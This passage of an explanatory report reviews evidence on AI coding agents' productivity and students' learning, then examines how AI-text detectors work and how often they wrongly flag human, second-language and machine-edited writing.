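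This result is now mainly of historical interest as an estimate of speed. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had also kept some tasks out of the trial. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", because the same task would take 20 hours without AI.

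The mismatch between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart that is nice to have but unimportant. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

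Records of actual work show that programmers produce more code when they use AI agents. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the project. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers over about four months. Those who adopted agents merged roughly 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they otherwise would have, even though they already had older AI tools.

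Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured finished work as well as code. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. Agents raised the number of lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%.

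Agents have improved since those records end. In a small pilot, METR gave people eight hours to make a program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using its Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. The best models still need supervision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

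So the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what agents can do by late 2026, but an increase in code doesn't reliably show how much an organisation gains. An August 2026 McKinsey study, cited in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found that productivity had at least doubled in 25% of organisations and fallen in 30%.

### What tests and reviewers can check

Code is easier to check than essays and stories because people can run it. Suppose a library wants a program that charges 20 pence a day for overdue books, up to £5. A tester can enter 10 days and check that the charge is £2, then enter 40 days and check that it is £5. As with the reports of security flaws, the result is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A reviewer then reads the code to see whether it is clear and fits the rest of the system.

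Tests check only the cases that someone thought to include, which is a particular weakness in security. Suppose the library also lets members view their bills online. A test logs in as a member, opens bill 1041 and checks that the amount is right. The test would pass even if the member could read a neighbour's bill by changing 1041 to 1042 in the web address, which would be a serious flaw. Human programmers make this mistake too. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may overlook the same problem in both, so a team should have someone else look for ways to misuse the program.

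Human review is meant to catch such flaws, but agents add to reviewers' work. In Chen and Stratton's data, adopting agents led to longer review times, more comments and a larger share of changes that needed revision. They conclude that review had become the bottleneck. O'Reilly reports figures consistent with this from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. Activity across its service rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. The share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. We would expect these figures if code became easier to write but no easier to check, though they don't prove that AI was the cause.

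Whether an agent wrote a code change can matter to the reviewer. Before coding agents, a contributor who submitted 500 lines had usually spent hours on them, so reviewers could treat the effort as a weak sign of care. An agent can produce 500 lines in minutes, and the reviewer may be the first person to read them. A reviewer can reasonably ask any contributor to explain a change and show that they tested it.

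### Learning, skill and ownership

Passing tests shows that a program works, but a teacher usually wants to know whether the student understands it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own programs and added new features with only the chatbot's help.

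The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions. They did only slightly better than the others at extending their programs, despite starting with better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, though less interested students may be more likely to work that way.

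Agents also made the finished program less useful as evidence of skill. Students who already knew more about web programming built better games with a chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference to games built with an agent. It still predicted how well agent users answered the questions. An examiner who marks only the program could therefore give a novice and an expert the same grade, while a few questions about the code would tell them apart.

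Both groups in the experiment had AI help, so the results support choosing the right kind of help more than they support a ban. A programming course could allow short examples and forbid agents until students can write the basic parts themselves. A shop owner who needs a website quickly has no such reason to avoid an agent, though someone should still understand the code well enough to repair it.

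Loss of skill among people who already have it is harder to establish. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That shows a strong preference for AI, but the developer may still be able to work well without it. To measure a loss, researchers would need to test the same people's unaided work before and after months of use. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* cites studies suggesting that people's independent creative work may suffer after they stop using AI, which is a reason for concern but little evidence of effects over a career. A lost skill also matters more in some jobs than in others. Balepur and colleagues point to work that is too confidential for an AI service, to outages, and to errors that someone has to recognise in time, such as an agent deleting a database.

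Critics also fear that people will feel less ownership of work they did not write, though the evidence on how people feel is more favourable. Noy and Zhang's participants enjoyed their tasks more with ChatGPT, and Li and colleagues found that people who planned stories for AI to write still enjoyed the work. But people can enjoy a task without being able to answer for the result. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred agents for their speed and ease of use, even though the students reported understanding their own code less well.

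## What detectors measure, and how often they flag unassisted human writing

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are, some compare how two language models score the text, and others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Watermarking, by contrast, requires the maker of a language model to build a hidden pattern into its output in advance.

### Scores from word probabilities

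The simplest detectors run a language model over a text and record the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising the text is to the model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model assigns the four words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the text's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the uncertainty at each word equals that of a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. If the third word had a probability of only 0.01, the perplexity would be about 7.5. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.04 for the first text.

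Language models mostly pick likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity, and a detector can flag every text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. But perplexity also depends on the kind of text. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports an average log-perplexity of 3.19 for Czech essays by native-speaking schoolchildren and 2.40 for human-written Czech Wikipedia articles. A detector that flagged every text with a log-perplexity below 2.40 would clear most of the essays but flag about half of the Wikipedia articles.

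Machine text can also have high perplexity if someone asks for something odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem". The researchers asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who knows the request expects both words, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are a surprising pair. The answer's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine texts.

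### Comparing two models

Hans and colleagues' answer was Binoculars, a detector that asks whether a text is surprising for its subject. It uses two closely related language models:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

The top of the fraction, the log-perplexity, measures how surprising the words are to one model. The bottom measures how far the two models' predictions differ at the same points in the text, which gives a baseline for how surprising a machine's choices would be there. An unusual subject raises both numbers. In an invented example, the baseline for a capybara story is 3.2. A machine's version with a log-perplexity of 2.4 scores 0.75, while a person's version at 3.1 scores 0.97. Hans and colleagues treat scores below 0.901 as machine-written. GPT-4's real capybara text scored 0.73.

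The detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts in its developers' tests on news, stories and student essays, at a threshold that flagged one human text in 10,000. Those ChatGPT texts came from GPT-3.5, and the result has not carried over to newer models and scientific prose. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars and three other openly available detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 language models had rewritten. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts, all four detectors missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites.

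### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between human and machine text from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno also built their own, and their procedure shows the usual steps:

1. They collected 34,925 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT.
2. They had each of the 23 models rewrite 4,000 of them.
3. They took RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained it on 3,164 of the human abstracts and an equal number of rewrites, all labelled.
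4. They set the threshold on 30,925 other human abstracts, so that the classifier flagged 1% of them.
5. They tested it on the abstracts of 791 papers that it had not trained on.

A classifier trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's rewrites. But a classifier trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model, so developers have to keep retraining their classifiers.

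Running many classifiers and flagging any text that at least one of them flags raises the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23, each with a false positive rate of about 1%, and together the classifiers flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. (If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.) A teacher who pastes an essay into several detectors and believes whichever one flags it is making the same mistake on a smaller scale.

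Classifiers can also learn patterns that have little to do with authorship. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on Czech news, non-fiction and fiction. It flagged only 0.3% of human-written texts of those kinds, but 66% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT. It also wrongly flagged 28% of the schoolchildren's essays, whose files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the page. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate rose to 58%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of a human author.

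Commercial developers have more data and put more work into reducing false positives. Pangram Labs says it uses "hard-negative mining", searching for human texts that its classifier wrongly flags and retraining on them.

### Watermarks

In a common kind of watermark, the program uses the preceding words and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before it writes each word. It then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In ordinary text about half should be green by chance, and the usual test is

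z = (green words − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

where n is the number of words. If 260 words out of 400 are green, z is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, which would almost never happen by chance.

The program can favour green words only where several words would do, and in proofreading the next word is nearly always the one the writer already used. In version A of the laboratory report, in the section on grammar correction, the program changed three of the 30 words. Even if all three were green, we would expect about 16.5 green words instead of 15, and z would be only 0.55, which is well within chance. A watermark check would therefore rarely flag proofread text, which is an advantage for a policy that permits proofreading.

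A watermark also doesn't depend on the writer's style, so in principle it shouldn't put second-language writers at more risk than anyone else. But as Hans and colleagues point out, only someone with full control of the generating model can add one. A school therefore depends on the companies that run the models, and text without a watermark may come from a model that doesn't add one.

### The 2023 study of second-language writers

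The best-known evidence against detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are mostly 13 or 14.

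Liang and colleagues proposed that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and sentence patterns, which makes their text more predictable and lowers its perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. To test the idea, the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the average flag rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, their flag rate rose from 5% to 57%. The researchers also found that conference papers from before ChatGPT had lower perplexity if their authors were based in countries where English is not the native language.

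The vocabulary experiment is good evidence that word choice affected those detectors. The 61% figure is weaker evidence about second-language writers in general, because it comes from 91 essays on one forum, and the American comparison group differed in age and task as well as first language. Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, warns that the results may not apply to current systems.

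Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024), by contrast, found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors they built for essays from a large writing assessment. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), a review of the field, calls Liang and colleagues' dataset small and concludes that carefully developed detectors need not be biased. This correction applies to detectors that specialists built for a known kind of essay. A college that buys a general-purpose tool can't assume that its developer took the same care.

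Al Ali and colleagues found that a limited vocabulary lowers the perplexity of second-language writing, while grammar and spelling errors raise it. Errors raise perplexity because language models assign misspelt words a low probability. The errors mattered more in Czech, which has many word endings that learners can get wrong. Learners' essays had an average log-perplexity of 3.48, compared with 3.19 for native schoolchildren's. Vocabulary mattered more in the English essays that Liang and colleagues studied, where the averages were 2.50 for the TOEFL writers and 2.99 for the Americans.

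If that is right, a detector based on perplexity is most likely to flag second-language writers who use simple words and make few mistakes. Careful students would then be at more risk than careless ones, and correcting errors would increase a student's risk.

Al Ali and colleagues also tested Plagramme, a commercial detector. It flagged 2% of the Czech learners' essays and 1% of the native schoolchildren's, a difference that could be chance. On Liang and colleagues' English essays, it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the American ones. The 23% rate is much lower than 61%, but a gap remains between the TOEFL and American essays. Low perplexity does not explain that gap, because Plagramme's scores on those essays were almost unrelated to perplexity.

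Detectors can also be biased in which machine text they miss. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 samples that varied by the writer's age, dialect and other characteristics. The main disparity was that the detectors caught less of the machine text written in the style of underrepresented groups.

### Tests of leading commercial detectors

The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. These are the shares that each tool wrongly flagged:

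| Detector | Blogs | Fiction | Science | All 495 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 1% | 10% | 1% | 4% |

According to Epoch AI, Pangram's classifier does not use perplexity, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness" (how much the level of surprise varies across a text). GPTZero's result suggests that a tool can use perplexity without flagging many human texts. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were in fiction, so a short-story magazine using it would wrongly flag authors far more often than a science journal would.

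A detector can make no mistakes in a test and still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 unrelated passages. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. More importantly, the authors were well-known writers, who probably have more distinctive styles than most students. Their work had also been public for years, so the detectors' developers may have used some of it as examples of human writing.

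Detectors also rarely flagged professional human writing in other tests. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 *PNAS* abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) or any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) is the most useful test for a university because the writers were ordinary applicants. It covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the last deadline of the 2020 to 2022 admissions cycles, so any flag on an essay from those cycles was almost certainly a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8%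 of applicants in those cycles, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no higher rate of false flags for international applicants or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores.

The programme received about 1,240 applications a year, so at those rates GPTZero would wrongly flag about ten applicants a year and Pangram about four. The rates depend on which verdicts count as a flag. Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI written" verdicts. When they also counted less confident verdicts and texts labelled "mixed", its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its tool, but they got similar results with Pangram.

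These findings apply to particular versions. Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2, as did Nakajima and Mizuno, and Pangram retired that version on 30 September 2026. Pangram's own figure for its newer detector is one mistake per 24,000 documents.

Commercial detectors differ in how often they flag human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a small test on ten articles that the Guild, an American writers' organisation, published between 2020 and 2022. The Pangram and Grammarly detectors flagged none of them. Sidekicker rated all ten as mostly machine-written, and ZeroGPT reported some machine text in every one.

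### The same manuscripts before and after human editing

Native and second-language writers may also differ in ways other than language background, which complicates comparisons between them. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each non-native speaker's original document with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. Customers had sent the 135,389 documents to Wordvice, an English-language editing company, between 2018 and 2025. About half were academic texts, and more than a third were for admissions. Company policy let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation, but not to rewrite.

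The researchers calculated an edit ratio by adding the characters that the editor deleted to those the editor inserted, then dividing by the length of the original. The median was 17.5%. They then ran both versions through 13 openly available detectors. This table shows the share flagged among the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, when customers could hardly have used a chatbot:

| Detector | Type | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
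|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Simple probability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | Simple probability score | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | Simple probability score | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | Simple probability score | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Refined probability score | 24.7% | 30.1% |
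| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | Refined probability score | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | Refined probability score | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | Refined probability score | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Refined probability score | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | Two-model comparison | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the false positive rate on the same human documents ran from almost 0 to 100%, depending on the detector. (The paper also has a second set of figures for the same period that differs for some detectors. RADAR's rate on the originals, for example, is 88.3% there.)

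The highest rates reflect the choice of threshold more than the detectors themselves. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, that threshold corresponds to a log-perplexity of 5, or a perplexity of about 148. The English essays that Al Ali and colleagues measured had average log-perplexities of 2.50 and 2.99, so a threshold of 5 would flag almost any fluent text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on this choice.

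A better threshold would lower the false positive rate, but it would not necessarily make these tools useful. Four of the 13 missed most machine rewrites in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, which used a strict threshold. Park and colleagues' study included no machine-written texts, so Binoculars' false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't show that it can distinguish them from human writing, since a detector that never flagged anything would have had a rate of 0%.

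The effect of editing is more reliable evidence, because the same rule was applied to both versions of each document. An editor's changes made MAGE much less likely to flag a document and LastDE+ more likely to. Heavier editing usually produced larger shifts. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes wording more predictable, which raises scores based on word probabilities, while classifiers may respond to other features of polished prose. Their data are correlational and can't confirm the cause.

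The shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how much scores moved. Editing is therefore one of many influences on a score, but if a detector measured only who wrote a text, a human editor's corrections should hardly change its score.

One of the three authors works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. Wordvice benefits if universities and journals stop treating polished English as suspicious. This is a reason to repeat the study with another company's documents, although it would be hard to produce such large differences among the detectors by choosing texts selectively. A bigger limitation for policy writers is that the study tested no commercial detectors, so the results don't show how Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin would respond to the same edits. The study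 also can't measure bias against second-language writers, because it included no manuscripts by native speakers.

### Which warnings still hold

Many free and openly available detectors still flag large amounts of human writing, at least at the thresholds people are likely to use. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) audited three commercial detectors and one open-source detector and found a similar gap in quality. A teacher who pastes an essay into the first free detector they find has little reason to trust the result.

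The claim that detectors flag most second-language writers is out of date for Pangram and GPTZero. The admissions study is strong evidence against it for adults with fairly advanced English. Plagramme and Originality.ai have low error rates on some kinds of writing and rates of 10% or more on others. All these tools miss more machine text when someone has tried to disguise it.

The commercial tests above concentrate on professionals and graduate applicants, with texts of a few hundred words, so detectors remain largely untested on beginners in English, dyslexic writers, younger pupils and texts as short as a 60-word exam answer. Detectors may also be more likely to wrongly flag very conventional academic prose. In *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, Za’rour and Altakhaineh (2026) studied one second-language writer whose manuscripts detectors had repeatedly flagged,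 and found many of the features that make text predictable, such as set phrases and a steady formal tone. They chose the writer because of those flags, and they simulated detection instead of testing commercial products, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

An institution can estimate a detector's false positive rate on its own students' work. With permission, it could run several hundred pieces written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 through the exact version and settings it plans to use. Every flag would almost certainly be a mistake. If 300 texts by different students produced no flags, the false positive rate for that kind of work would probably be below 1%. The institution should check work by second-language and dyslexic students separately, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. It should also repeat the test whenever the company changes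 the detector.

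## How detectors treat edited and translated writing

A detector that flags an essay proofread by a machine has correctly detected that a machine changed the wording, but the student has broken no rule if the school permits such proofreading. Some commercial detectors achieve low false positive rates, but those rates were measured on writing that no machine had touched, so we also need to know how often the detectors flag edited writing.

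### How often light editing leads to a flag

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors on 300 human texts and on versions of those texts polished by five language models. The originals, which included speeches and paper abstracts, predate the wide use of language models. Each model polished each text at eleven settings. Four settings named a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven named a percentage of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning had drifted too far, which left 14,713 texts including the originals.

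Their example of extremely minor polishing is a diary entry about a new house and some films. GPT-4o added a few commas, capitalised "wednesday" and "bethany", and italicised the film titles, which few teachers would object to.

Saha and Feizi set each detector's threshold where it best separated human texts from fully generated ones. At those thresholds, most detectors flagged 1% to 8% of the unedited human texts, and all of them flagged minimally polished texts more often. GLTR, a simple detector based on word probabilities, flagged 7% of the originals and 41% of the versions with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Among the commercial detectors, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of texts polished to the same degree by Llama 2 7B, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

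Those commercial figures probably overstate the risk from a modern grammar tool. Llama 2 7B is a small, old model, and it seems to have changed the text more than it was supposed to. Each model was asked to produce 1,200 versions at the four named degrees, but the final collection includes only 744 from Llama 2, compared with 1,152 from GPT-4o. Averaged over the detectors, the flag rate for extremely minor polishing was 45% with Llama 2 and between 25% and 32% with the other four models. Saha and Feizi interpret this as a bias against older and smaller models, but heavier rewriting could produce the same pattern.

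They also found that many detectors barely responded to the amount of editing. One classifier flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the request was to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was to change 75%. A flag from such a detector is almost useless for distinguishing light editing from heavy rewriting.

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier, using ten models to polish them. The best commercial detector, Originality.AI, flagged 8 of the 100 unedited articles it was given. It flagged 88 when Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished the articles after being told to change 10% of the words.

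The researchers also measured how much each model changed the text. They divided the number of different words that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either. If a model replaces one word in ten and the text repeats no words, the versions share nine words out of eleven, a similarity of 0.82. The third column below gives a rough share of words replaced, calculated from the measured similarities in the same way.

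| Model told to change 10% | Similarity to original | Words replaced, roughly | Flagged by Originality.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 15% | 26% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 20% | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 0.65 | 21% | 29% |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 21% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.45 | 38% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.36 | 47% | 82% |
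| Kimi K2 | 0.32 | 51% | 72% |

Only Claude stayed within the 10% limit, and its polishing hardly raised the flag rate. Most of the other models changed much more than the instruction allowed, so the jump from 8% to 88% is poor evidence about light polishing. But the amount of change doesn't fully explain the flag rates. Llama 4 and Mistral replaced about the same share of words, yet Originality.AI flagged 29% of one model's versions and 88% of the other's. Two writers who got the same amount of help could therefore face very different risks of being flagged because they used different tools.

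The exact figures need some caution. Almohaimeed and colleagues entered the articles into the commercial detectors by hand, and their Originality.AI results are identical at the 10% and 25% settings for all ten models. This would be a strange coincidence, so it may be a recording error.

They also asked chatbots whether a person or a machine had written each article, as a teacher without a detector might. Claude 4 Sonnet classified 84% of the unedited human articles correctly, but only 58% after Llama 3 polished them under the 10% instruction. GPT-4o almost never classified a human writer's work as machine-written, mainly because it classified nearly everything as human, including about 84% of the fully generated articles.

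### When the program rewrites

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested heavier changes, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract. For one, the model refined the abstract and saw nothing else. For another, it refined the abstract with the full article as background. For the third, it wrote a fresh abstract from the article alone. These are the shares that each detector flagged, at a threshold of 0.5:

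| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article as background | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The 2013–15 columns are the easiest to interpret, because no chatbot could have helped with the originals. Pangram flagged none of the originals but nearly two-thirds of the refined versions. This is good performance for a test of machine wording, but it would be a bad result for a journal that lets authors refine their English this way, because Pangram would flag most of the authors who did.

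The 64% and 38% are flag rates for rewriting, so they don't quite support the paper's conclusion that detectors punish acceptable help. The abstract describes the refined versions as lightly edited, but the researchers acknowledge that the prompt asked the model to rewrite the text to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, and did not restrict it to grammar. A request to fix only mistakes would probably produce fewer flags, but the study didn't test one.

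Nobody knows how many of the 2023–25 originals were written with help from a language model. Pangram flagged 27% of the original theology abstracts from those years and 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use chatbots more than chemists do, or the detector may be more likely to misclassify their own prose as machine-generated. The study found that texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but it pooled originals with rewrites, so this finding can't show which explanation is right.

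Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the flag rate for refined 2023–25 abstracts only from 85% to 80%. When the researchers ran the texts through a program built to disguise machine writing, both detectors missed more than 96% of the machine-generated versions. An honest author who refines an abstract can therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who generates an abstract and disguises it.

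Other detectors have the opposite problem with this kind of writing. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) studied tasks for which Wikipedia editors use language models: writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph, summarising an article, and rewording a biased passage neutrally. Four openly available detectors were at least 92% accurate when GPT-4o had written a Wikipedia article on a given topic. Their accuracy fell to between 47% and 73% on the editors' tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 53% to 56% for rewording biased passages, the task closest to ordinary editing, partly because many of those texts were single sentences.

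This seems to be because a model with source material and a narrow task has less freedom, so its text is closer to what a person would write. Detectors trained on easy examples can also rely on the wrong features. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a classifier on whole articles that a model had written from a title, it identified such articles perfectly but did no better than guessing on the editors' tasks. It had relied heavily on formatting marks, such as the "==" around Wikipedia headings. A classifier they trained on the editors' tasks worked on both. A buyer should therefore ask a detector's seller how it made its test texts, because high accuracy on "write an article about" prompts is a poor predictor of accuracy on edited writing.

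### From yes or no to a degree

A detector that gives only a yes or a no has to put a corrected essay in the same class as either the untouched one or the generated one. Saha and Feizi recommend that detectors report degrees of machine involvement instead. EditLens, which Thai and colleagues built mostly at the detection company Pangram Labs, does this with a score from 0 to 1. They trained it as follows:

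1. They collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages from before the release of ChatGPT.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit the texts, drawing on a list of 303 instructions, and also write fully generated counterparts.
3. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One of their two measures is 1 minus the similarity of the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that Doshi and Hauser used to compare stories.
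4. They trained a language model to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

The last step makes the tool usable, because a teacher rarely has the original. It also makes the score an estimate, because EditLens has learned what heavily edited texts usually look like but cannot check what this writer started with.

After inspecting examples, Thai and colleagues treated anything below a distance of 0.03 as fully human, to allow for small changes such as an added comma or a corrected typo. That is sensible, but a school that adopts the tool also accepts a detection company's view of how much a text can be edited and still count as human writing.

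To check the distances, three experienced readers compared an original with two edited versions and judged which of the two had more AI editing. Agreement between the readers and the measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. So the measure matches people's impressions reasonably well, though far from exactly.

EditLens was right 90% of the time when sorting texts into human, machine-edited and fully generated, against 75% for GPTZero and 73% for Pangram's existing detector. On Saha and Feizi's texts, the existing detector's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, while EditLens's rose with heavier polishing. However, Pangram was testing its own product on texts much like those it was trained on, and EditLens may perform worse elsewhere. In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), who built a competing tool, tested a smaller public version of EditLens. Its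 F1 on the same three-way task was 0.88 on the original test texts and 0.67 on emails, which it had not seen in training.

The most useful test for a policy on proofreading comes from Thai and colleagues, who applied nine of Grammarly's ready-made editing instructions to each of 197 human-written texts. Grammarly declined a few requests, which left 1,768 edited samples. "Fix any mistakes" had the lowest typical score, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" had the highest. Most teachers would probably rank these edits the same way, and a school could use such a score to tell light correction from heavy rewriting on average. But individual scores vary, so some corrected essays will score higher than some rewritten ones.

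The team also applied five edits in a row to human text, and the average detector score rose after each one. A careful student who goes back to a chatbot after every draft could therefore get a higher detector score than one who asks for a single big rewrite.

MixDetect, Bao and colleagues' tool, also estimates where in the text the editing happened. It gives each word a probability that a machine edited it and an estimate of how large the edit was. From these it calculates

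S = Q × M

where Q is the share of words affected, M is the average size of the changes to those words, and S is the overall amount of editing. Suppose a program makes small changes, of size 0.2, to 40% of the words in an essay. S is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. If it instead rewrites one paragraph, making changes of size 0.8 to 10% of the words, S is again 0.08. A teacher might accept the smoothing and want to ask about the paragraph, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

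Thai and colleagues argued that labelling single words as human or machine makes no sense in a paraphrased text. MixDetect partly avoids that objection because its labels describe how much a word has changed, without identifying who wrote it. Bao and colleagues made the labels by matching each edited training text with its original. An unchanged word counts as unedited, a replaced word gets a higher value the more its meaning differs from the original word's, and a new word gets the maximum.

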